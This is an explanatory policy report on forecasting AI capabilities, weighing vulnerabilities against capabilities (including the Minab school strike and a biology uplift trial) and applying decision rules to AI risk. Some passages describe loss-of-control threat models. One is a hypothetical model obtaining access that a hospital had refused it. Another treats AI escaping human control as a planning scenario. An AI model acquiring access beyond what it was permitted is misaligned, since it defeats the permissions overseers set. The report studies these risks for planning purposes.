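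Abilities also improve at different rates. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, and gave AI about an 80 percent chance of completing the easier task by the end of the year and a 20 percent chance of completing the harder one. Cotra scored the predictions that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI was far ahead of schedule in mathematics, where several systems had achieved perfect scores at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad and agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions. It was roughly on schedule in video and logistics. In logistics, nobody had documented an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, though Cotra thought it might be possible, and a wedding with 100 guests was clearly out of reach. Overall, AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent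 faster than Cotra had expected.

A planner in January who accepted Cotra's general view that progress would be fast could still have prepared for the wrong things first. The Riemann proof also leaves open what to prepare for first. Understanding AI suggests that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, or that it may be just what is needed to improve AI itself.

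Forecasters can't use trends to predict when AI will gain an ability that nobody has thought of testing. In early December 2026, the US government and eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in code-breaking and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, was still waiting for details but warned that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered in advance, some of which will look obvious afterwards.

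### Weak points in the measurements

RAND's review finds that leading benchmarks often **saturate** within two years, meaning that the best models score too highly for the test to measure further progress. Models may also have memorised the questions during training. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores may not be comparable with the old ones, in which case forecasters no longer have a continuous trend to extrapolate.

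Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones but ended up auditing the data. Costa gathered public records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Predicting ability from computing power requires figures for both on the same systems, and only seven of the 62 had them.

Of the 27 closed systems in the sample, whose developers keep the weights private, 19 had no estimate of the computing power used in training, including every one from 2026. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had such an estimate, but none had a METR task length. Forecasters therefore have the least public data on how the abilities of the most capable recent models relate to the computing power used to train them.

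A new version of a test can also change the measured trend, even when the AI systems are the same. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its task set. When task lengths doubled on the old version, they grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. If they doubled every seven months on the old version, they would therefore double about every 5.8 months on the new one. This estimate is rough because it uses only seven systems, and Costa's margin of error runs from about 5.0 to 6.9 months.

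Of the 71 main measurements in Costa's records, 52 came from METR. Costa doesn't blame METR, which has been open about its methods, but METR's results all depend on one set of tasks and one way of scoring them. If those tasks are unlike the work that matters, adding more of METR's results won't correct the error. Costa chose the systems for this analysis, so the percentages don't describe all AI research, and he doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible. He wants forecasters to say which version of which test a prediction refers to, and how they linked that version to earlier ones.

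In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that METR's tasks are unlike real work because automatic scoring needs tasks with a clear right answer, and real research is messier. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the METR trend implies. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than that trend predicted.

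Survey forecasts also depend on how and when the question is asked. RAND's review describes a large survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 for machines fully automating human labour. Some of that 69-year gap makes sense, since employers may take a long time to adopt a technology that already works. But rewording a question about the same event can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A year earlier, the median forecasts were 2060 and 2164.

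### How long until AI can replace programmers

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants to predict when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Even a perfect measure of task length would not be enough to predict this. The group acknowledges in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what task length would correspond to this point, or whether any finite length would.

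The group now prefers to measure "uplift", meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so its simplest model assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/T)

Here u₀ is the uplift today, *t* is the number of months from now, and *T* is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated in August 2026 that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an uplift of 20 would be enough to replace human programmers. On these estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

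The answer depends heavily on what uplift is today. A METR study measured uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4, and their answers over time suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months. Those figures give nine months, though employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them. A government starting an 18-month programme now would finish 15 months early on the first estimate and nine months late on the second.

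### What experts expected in November 2026

New evidence from inside Anthropic then changed many forecasts. In November 2026 METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz reports that the acceleration surprised METR's own team in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). One researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

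In August, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace of *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid progress. If METR is right, AI's contribution to research is now about five months ahead of that scenario. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with the group, had expected an AI that could take over all AI research in about 2030. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median is now 2027. The group says that METR's report influenced it more than any other single source. Outsiders can't fully check that report, because it relies on private data and some key findings are redacted.

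Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, also changed his mind. In July 2025 he told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040. By November 2026, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* (2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher who co-founded the automation company Mechanize, has been more cautious, telling Patel in a 2025 interview that AGI still seemed about three decades away. Epoch AI thinks a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland is how much they believe benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI.

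Others expect it sooner. Paul Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year if nobody slows down, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent.

The LEAP panel, when it answered in the spring, was far less hurried.

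| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Lifland | AI that can take over AI research | Median 2027 |
| Legg | AGI | 65% by 2028 |
| Patel | AI matching the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | AGI | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Erdil (in 2025) | AGI | About three decades away |

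The rows describe different events, so the gaps between them partly reflect definitions. Under LEAP's definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. LEAP's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40 percent. Both Erdil and the panel gave their answers before the autumn's proofs in mathematics and METR's report.

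Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI research resembles mathematics. Patel argues that it does, because both fields contain many modest improvements that a persistent enough AI can find, so AI research should soon see the same sudden progress as mathematics. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) also expects much faster gains within a year or two.

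Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion* sets out the opposing case. Naam argues that AI can still automate only short stretches of research, and that each further gain in ability needs exponentially more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last, probably because new ideas are getting harder to find. Both sides have data, with METR measuring how fast models improved and Garicano and Imas looking at what the improvement cost. Progress can speed up even as it gets more expensive, because a company can increase its spending for some time. Nobody yet knows how long it can keep doing so, but the next year or two should provide much better evidence.

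### Forecasts as material for scenarios

RAND's review concludes that planners should stop looking for the right date and use forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible, would matter a great deal and would make heavy demands on them. The review recommends treating AI the same way, starting with the scenarios for which agencies are least prepared. The Government Office for Science similarly wrote five scenarios for 2030 without ranking them.

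Forecasts still help planners decide which scenarios are plausible. Expert medians have been too late often enough that it would be a mistake to use the LEAP median as the earliest date worth preparing for. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence in 2027 is possible but less likely than not, would reject any plan that needs more time than that, as well as any plan that fails if the crucial events come later. A government that spent its entire AI budget on an emergency in 2027 might have nothing left for one in 2032.

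The review also advises planners to agree on signposts, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. The evidence needed depends on the decision, so security measures should be based on what AI can do, while retraining programmes can wait for changes in jobs and wages. If major advances could come within a few years, a yearly assessment is too slow, so the review recommends tracking several indicators continuously.

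Finally, it requires forecasts that depend on what people do. A minister who knows that the chance of disaster is 20 percent still doesn't know whether spending £50 million would reduce it to 15 percent or leave it unchanged. AI may eventually help with such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", they did significantly worse. Experts think the AI forecasters have improved since but still fall short of the best human forecasters, and the institute is building a test to measure the gap.

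## Whether vulnerabilities or capabilities give better warning

Forecasts of AI capabilities have often been late, so planners may hope for earlier warning from weaknesses they can inspect today. This works only if they can list the important weaknesses in advance. It also helps if those weaknesses change more slowly than AI models and are a good guide to where harm will occur. Events in 2026 provided some evidence on each point.

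### Ciphers that needed only patience

In 1809 Napoleon had his stepson Eugène send a coded letter to Marshal Marmont, whose troops were on the Adriatic coast, far from the rest of the French army. The letter explained where the French and allied forces were. The code used 155 signs, including several for each common letter of the alphabet, so counting how often each sign appeared would not easily reveal what it meant.

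Nobody had published a complete reading until September 2026, when Carter Church, an engineer with no codebreaking experience, gave a poor scan of the letter to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* describes how the model found a partial key online that a historian had compiled without connecting it to this letter. The key covered about a third of the text, and the model worked out the rest. Church could check the result because a wrong key would almost certainly have produced nonsense. According to Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026), the model ran for about six hours, though Church spent a few evenings on the project.

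Other old ciphers were solved at about the same time. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ones, says that people have used AI to crack most of them since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*. So somebody had listed the weak points in advance. Church explains that traditional methods work on such ciphers but take so much labour that historians leave many of them alone, which suggests that they had stayed secret because there were too few patient experts.

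Suppose an archive holds 200 coded letters and an expert needs three weeks to read each one. One expert would take more than 11 years to read them all. A model that needs six hours for each would finish in 50 days, and seven copies of it would finish in about a week. Tomokiyo's list showed which secrets were still unread, but a planner would have had to watch what AI could do to know when they could be read quickly.

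Modern encryption depends on hard mathematics, but many ordinary protections still resemble old ciphers like the one in Marmont's letter, which could be broken through tedious work. For example, a small clinic with outdated software may have escaped attack so far only because no skilled criminal would spend a week on it. A planner can look for such cases by asking which attacks are possible today but not worth the trouble.

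*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the usual tools for ranking software flaws were designed for human attackers whose abilities change slowly. The tools can't represent AI progress that quickly changes which flaws an attacker can exploit. A list of weaknesses therefore needs an estimate of the skilled labour each attack requires, and those estimates need revising when a new model comes out.

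Other weaknesses, such as the 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, are not on any list. Inspectors could have examined that code at any time, but people learned of the flaw only when a model could find it.

Lists of vulnerabilities can also include weaknesses that don't exist. For more than 25 years, some people suspected that the US National Security Agency had hidden a back door in numbers it supplied for a common type of encryption. TechRadar's *AI keeps breaking old encryption mysteries* reports that an internal Anthropic model traced the origin of five of these numbers in under half an hour and found no weakness. Most researchers already trusted the numbers, so little changed in practice. But an organisation that had replaced this encryption because of the rumour would have spent money on the wrong problem.

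### Old habits and new dependence

Some weaknesses change slowly. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He warned that AI could speed up such errors if it copies what the military already does. At any time since 1988, planners could have prepared for the risk that overloaded people won't question a label, and they would have needed no forecast about AI to do so.

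But how much depends on such a weakness can change within months. In January 2026 the US defence secretary promised an "AI-first" strategy, and in late February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps choose targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and that much of this work took minutes with Maven.

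Some staff expected Maven to notice outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it. If both accounts are right, each side was relying on the other to check the data, a weakness that did not exist when people did the whole job by hand.

Better software can increase the number of errors if people rely on it more. Suppose a tool misses 1 in 10 outdated records, and careful staff miss 1 in 10 of those that get past it. Then 1 percent of outdated records slip through. The developer improves the tool so that it misses only 1 in 20. The staff are impressed, stop looking closely, and miss 9 in 10 of the records that get past it. Now 4.5 percent slip through, although a test of the tool alone would show half as many misses as before.

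People can also repair such weaknesses quickly. After the war's first strikes, Palantir gave Maven a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the feature had already found some anomalies. An inspection of how staff use an AI tool may therefore be out of date after the next software update, whereas one of an electricity grid may be useful for years.

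### What 153 novices could do with AI

The case for watching capabilities depends on the assumption that a model with higher test scores will make a harmful task easier for real people. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on written biology tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied whether this knowledge would help beginners with practical laboratory work.

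The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, of 77, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their computers. Both groups worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

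The main question was how many people in each group would complete all the core tasks. The researchers had planned for a large difference between the groups, and the specialists and superforecasters had predicted one.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

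The number of people who finished differed by only one between the groups, so the trial did not show that AI helped, but it did not show that AI was useless either. So few people succeeded that AI could plausibly have had any effect between cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been and multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

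There were some signs that AI helped modestly. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which again includes the possibility of no benefit.

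Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people using AI became less convinced it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped. This is mildly encouraging about over-reliance, since people can lose misplaced trust within weeks. But a failed experiment is obvious to the person doing it, while an outdated database entry may look the same as a correct one.

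The trial tested models from mid-2025, and Anthropic has since treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower weapons threshold, so the result is weak evidence of how much a current model could help. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with AI never showed it a photograph of their work. A determined person might use AI better. But the researchers also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which somebody working alone would have to find and pay for.

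The written tests therefore gave their warning too early in 2025. This is less dangerous than a late warning, but it can lead developers to block honest biologists from using a model that would have helped few attackers. The trial did not measure vulnerabilities, so it can't show that they would have given a better warning.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that an AI model had gained a dangerous new ability.

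The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian naval unit, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site. For years, satellite images had shown a separating wall, new entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for civilians near targets, and according to Zee News, none of their members reviewed the site. NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped': Ex-CIA Chief On Iran School Bombing* summarises an account in which officials said the school went into Maven with its old label and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

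Most of these details come from Bloomberg's September investigation, which relied on anonymous officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. The officials blamed outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI, among other lapses. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the inquiry had been almost complete for several months. O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26.

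People dispute how much AI contributed. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military used AI mainly to find moving or unknown targets, while human analysts had compiled the list of fixed ones over decades. His sources thought AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Former CIA director David Petraeus believes that a human made the decision with AI's help. None of the reporting shows that an AI system chose the school on its own.

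A test in November weakens the idea that AI would have caught the error. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, asked several models to mark military targets on satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025, in which the wall was visible. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials when told the images were real, more often than any other model. Anthropic called the results unacceptable. The test suggests that newer pictures alone might not have prevented the mistake, although marking targets on a photograph is a different task from searching public records for a school. The test also does not show that the military used any of these models in the strike.

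Albergotti's sources and Bloomberg's disagree about AI's role, but both describe an intelligence failure in which the site's conversion to a school was missed or not passed on. In this case, vulnerabilities would have given better warning than capabilities, because an inspector could have found the unconnected databases and missing reviews before the war, while a test for dangerous AI abilities would not have revealed either problem.

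But this is only one case, and people know about it because it ended badly. The Pentagon presumably has many old records and unconnected systems, most of which never kill anyone. An inspector might have listed them all without showing that this one was urgent. It was urgent partly because of the speed that AI allowed. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Even if the error rate stays the same, ten times as many strikes produce ten times as many mistakes, and people who have only minutes to check a target will probably miss more errors. An inspector who didn't know what Maven could do would have underestimated the danger.

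### Tracing the path from both ends

Like Murray and colleagues, Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. They warn that analysts may overestimate or underestimate risk if they ignore how a model's abilities combine with attackers' behaviour and targets' weaknesses. The written biology tests would have led analysts to overestimate the risk from the novices of 2025, while a planner who looked only for dangerous abilities would have underestimated the risk at Minab.

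Combining these parts into one model of risk is hard because each may affect every other, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five parts to 45 with ten. Most current models treat the parts as independent, although Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified. In the example of the improved software, the drop in the tool's error rate caused the staff's to rise, so an analyst who assumed independence would have predicted fewer errors instead of more. Records of past incidents are only a partial remedy because they often don't show what AI contributed, as in the argument over Maven.

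Wisakanto and colleagues have proposed a method, summarised by Jackson and colleagues, that considers both capabilities and vulnerabilities. It adapts the risk assessments engineers use for nuclear plants. Those assessments assume that people can specify in advance most of the ways a plant could fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system. Assessors therefore go through the system's features one by one, including its abilities, its specialised knowledge, the tools and opportunities it has for acting, and the areas of society it could affect.

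The assessors work forward from each ability to the harms it could cause, and backward from each area of society to the features of the AI that could cause harm there. They ask what the system could do if it were very good at something and what could go wrong if it did it badly, so they might have considered a model that can't tell a school from a barracks. They place each risk in a broad band instead of giving it an exact probability, and write down their assumptions.

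In the earlier payments example, the forward path might start with a model that is good at corrupting backups and lead to slower repairs and a longer outage. The backward path might start with the outage and lead to a repair firm that serves every bank, and then to an AI assistant at that firm that can install software on all the banks' computers. Somebody who worked only forward might never think of the repair firm, while somebody who worked only backward might miss the threat to the backups if they didn't know what the model could do.

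Jackson and colleagues consider the method robust, but Wisakanto co-wrote their paper, so their judgment isn't independent. They also list validating risk models as one of the field's open problems. Analysts who work from both vulnerabilities and capabilities can still miss possibilities they haven't thought of.

### Capability, access and permission

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) combines vulnerabilities and capabilities in a single condition. It covers cases where people can no longer control AI systems, from mishaps that are easy to contain to human extinction. It describes society as being in a "state of vulnerability" when advanced AI systems have, or could obtain for themselves, enough capability, access and permission to cause a loss of control. A disaster then needs only a trigger, such as a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction.

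Vulnerability assessments cover what people outside the AI system can change, because nobody yet understands well which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. Before an organisation uses an AI system, it should ask whether the setting is high-stakes, such as a power grid or a weapons programme, and whether a failure could spread to other systems. It should then ask whether the AI needs each tool, and give it only the permissions the task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. An organisation can take these steps today without forecasting AI capabilities, and can repeat them at any time.

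Stix and colleagues nevertheless expect society to reach the state of vulnerability, because economic and strategic pressures reward organisations that give AI more to do. They consider it highly unlikely that society could then avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, since systems might occasionally malfunction even if researchers solved the alignment problem. This argument is theoretical, and it is persuasive largely because it has no deadline. An event with a constant 1 percent chance each year is more likely than not to happen within 70 years, but has only about a 10 percent chance of happening within ten. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the yearly chance, so a government can't use the argument to decide how much to spend this decade.

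Checking only vulnerabilities or only capabilities can miss a new danger. Suppose a hospital lets an AI assistant read patient records, and later lets it install software updates too, so that staff don't have to wait for a technician. The model hasn't changed, but a malfunction could now disable every computer in the building. Only a review of permissions would reveal the change. Alternatively, the hospital might leave the permissions alone while its supplier replaces the model with one that can find flaws in software. The new model might be able to obtain access that the hospital had refused to give it. The hospital would learn of this danger only if somebody had tested the model, because a review of permissions would find nothing new.

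## How much weight a worst case should carry in a decision

Two officials who agree on which AI disasters are possible and how likely each one is can still disagree about what to do. One may refuse to run any risk of catastrophe, while the other accepts a small risk in return for faster medical progress. They are following different **decision rules**, which are methods for choosing between options based on their possible results. Abraham Wald, Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Savage set out several such rules around 1950. These rules factor in how large each loss is, unlike the pass-or-fail rules in the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues.

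### Three policies and three futures

This toy table uses invented figures for a government that must choose an AI policy today. Each figure is the sum of three losses: the cost of the policy, the damage from AI and the benefits people miss out on.

| | Slow progress | Continued progress | Very fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Build resilience | 10 | 18 | 70 |
| Halt AI broadly | 40 | 40 | 45 |

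Building resilience means paying for things like backups and repair teams. Halting prevents most of the damage, but people lose much of the benefit of AI.

**Expected loss** is the average loss, weighted by probability. Suppose the government gives slow progress a 60 percent chance, continued progress 35 percent and very fast progress 5 percent. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 0.60 × 0 + 0.35 × 30 + 0.05 × 100, or 15.5, compared with 15.8 for resilience and 40.25 for halting. A planner who minimizes expected loss would therefore do nothing. AI forecasters disagree by far more than one percentage point, but moving a single point from slow to very fast progress would change the planner's choice to resilience, because the expected loss would be 16.5 for doing nothing and 16.4 for resilience.

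**Minimax loss** needs no probabilities. The planner finds the largest loss each policy could bring and picks the policy whose largest loss is smallest. The largest losses are 100, 70 and 45, so the planner halts AI. Philosophers usually call this rule **maximin** because they count gains instead of losses and pick the policy with the best worst result.

Under **minimax regret**, the planner compares each policy's loss with that of the best policy in the same future. If progress is very fast, halting is best, with a loss of 45. Doing nothing would lose 100, so its regret is 55.

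| | Slow progress | Continued progress | Very fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 12 | 55 | 55 |
| Build resilience | 10 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Halt AI broadly | 40 | 22 | 0 | 40 |

Resilience has the smallest maximum regret, so the planner chooses it. Three reasonable-sounding rules have now produced three different policies from one table.

Hurwicz mixed pessimism with optimism. The planner picks a number α between 0 and 1 and gives each policy a score:

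score = α × largest loss + (1 − α) × smallest loss

The planner chooses the option with the lowest score. With these figures, that means doing nothing if α is below 0.25, building resilience if it is between 0.25 and about 0.55, and halting AI if it is higher. The law professor Daniel Farber has recommended that regulators strike a similar balance when they face extreme but uncertain dangers, as The Regulatory Review's *The "α-Precautionary Principle"* (2012) describes. Choosing α is difficult because the planner cannot learn from the evidence about AI how pessimistic to be.

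In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for people who know something about the probabilities but can't settle on one figure. Under **maxmin expected utility**, the planner calculates each policy's expected loss under every set of probabilities that seems reasonable, then judges the policy by the highest result. Suppose continued progress keeps its 35 percent chance, but very fast progress could have any chance from 2 to 20 percent. The highest expected loss is 30.5 for doing nothing, 24.8 for resilience and 41 for halting, so the planner builds resilience. The rule gives the same answer as expected loss when only one set of probabilities seems reasonable, and the same answer as minimax when every possible set does.

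The rule also explains the common bets on Ellsberg's urn. A bet on red wins on exactly 30 of the 90 balls, while a bet on black might win on none. A bet on "black or yellow" wins on exactly 60, while "red or yellow" might win on only 30. Someone who judges each bet by its worst possible odds will choose red and then "black or yellow", as many people do.

### Adding a fourth scenario

Suppose an adviser now proposes a fourth future, in which an AI escapes human control and what the government did beforehand makes little difference. In that future, doing nothing loses 1,000, resilience loses 950 and halting loses 990. Each figure is now the largest loss for its option, so the planner who follows minimax switches from halting to resilience, although the other three futures have not changed.

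Under minimax, whoever chooses which scenarios to include determines the decision. The planner would switch even if the new scenario had a one in a billion chance. A planner who uses expected loss and the original probabilities would prefer resilience to doing nothing only if the new scenario had a chance of at least about 0.6 percent. A minimum likelihood for including a risk, like the one in Britain's older risk register guide, can therefore matter more to a minimax planner than anything done with the risk after it is included.

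Adding the fourth scenario doesn't change the choice under minimax regret, but adding a policy can. Suppose somebody suggests seizing every large data centre, which would lose 60 under slow or continued progress and 20 under very fast progress. Across the original three futures, the largest regret becomes 80 for doing nothing, 50 for resilience, 40 for halting and 60 for seizing the data centres. The planner now chooses to halt AI because its largest regret is the smallest of these, even though nobody will adopt the proposal that changed the choice.

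Treating all scenarios as equally likely doesn't solve the problem either. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this essentially arbitrary, since a planner who knows nothing about the probabilities has no reason to think them equal. Equal weighting favours resilience in the original three futures. But if the planner splits slow progress into five versions with identical losses, perhaps one for each possible cause of the slowdown, doing nothing has the lower average loss, at 18.6 compared with 19.7 for resilience.

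### Gardiner's conditions

In law and public policy, concern about worst cases often takes the form of the precautionary principle. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, distinguishes two versions. Under the weak version, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions against serious harm. Under the strong version, uncertainty is itself a reason to take precautions, so people must act to prevent any serious harm they can't rule out.

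The weak version of the precautionary principle leaves open how much to spend on precautions. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that the strong version is worse because it forbids every course of action, including inaction, since all of them carry some risk. For example, a hospital might miss a cancer because of a software fault if it uses an AI system to read scans, or because its staff are tired if it doesn't.

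The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006, based on the work of John Rawls. His example is a choice between two gambles. In one, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the other, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second gamble looks much more sensible. Gardiner recommends maximin when three conditions hold:

- people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
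- they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options they reject have outcomes they could hardly accept.

He adds that the threat must be realistic. The philosopher Hopster finds that this is the only point on which all scholars of the principle seem to agree. But calling a threat unrealistic means giving it a very low probability, as Sunstein points out, so even this version of maximin needs some view of how likely outcomes are.

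AI partly meets the first condition. Forecasters give probabilities of an AI catastrophe, but these vary widely, and nobody can check them against past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay, listed in *At a glance*, that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. If they are right, the first condition holds. That is awkward for them, because they oppose most of the restrictions that maximin might support.

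The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Most people care a great deal about new medicines and higher incomes, and Sunstein argues that removing AI's worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary benefits in money, health and safety. This is a strong objection to a broad halt but a much weaker one to screening synthetic DNA orders, which would cost little and leave nearly all of AI's benefits in place.

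Human extinction clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. But maximin helps only if the cautious option avoids such outcomes, and a national halt might leave a less careful government with the most powerful AI. Gardiner's conditions therefore fit some AI policies and not others, so a planner has to check them for each policy.

That judgment can also become outdated quickly. Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops were good cases for maximin, and the philosopher Jon Elster had made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein thinks the crop and nuclear power examples now look badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) casts doubt on whether any single principle could work. It describes several precautions that people take in navigation and argues that nobody can rank them on one scale from weak to strong.

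### The job in Chicago

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst result of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, while the worst result of the New York job is boredom. Maximin compares only these worst results, so anyone who follows it must take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the other job. They could also never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

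Suppose the Chicago job is worth 50 points more than the other, dying is a million points worse than living, and the plane has a 1 in 10 million chance of crashing. The expected loss from a crash is then a tenth of a point, far less than the 50 points gained. Harsanyi's deeper objection is that maximin makes behaviour depend entirely on an unlikely event, however unlikely it is. He concedes that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but argues that it does so only when expected utility would lead to nearly the same ones.

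Sunstein accepts much of this but rejects the common claim that maximin makes sense only for people with an unlimited dislike of risk. The New Yorker knows that crashes are rare, but a regulator facing true Knightian uncertainty doesn't know whether the worst case is unlikely, so choosing the safer option need not reflect an extreme attitude to risk. This defense of maximin applies only where people know nothing about the odds, which Sunstein considers fairly rare. More often they know a range, for example that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 and 5 percent.

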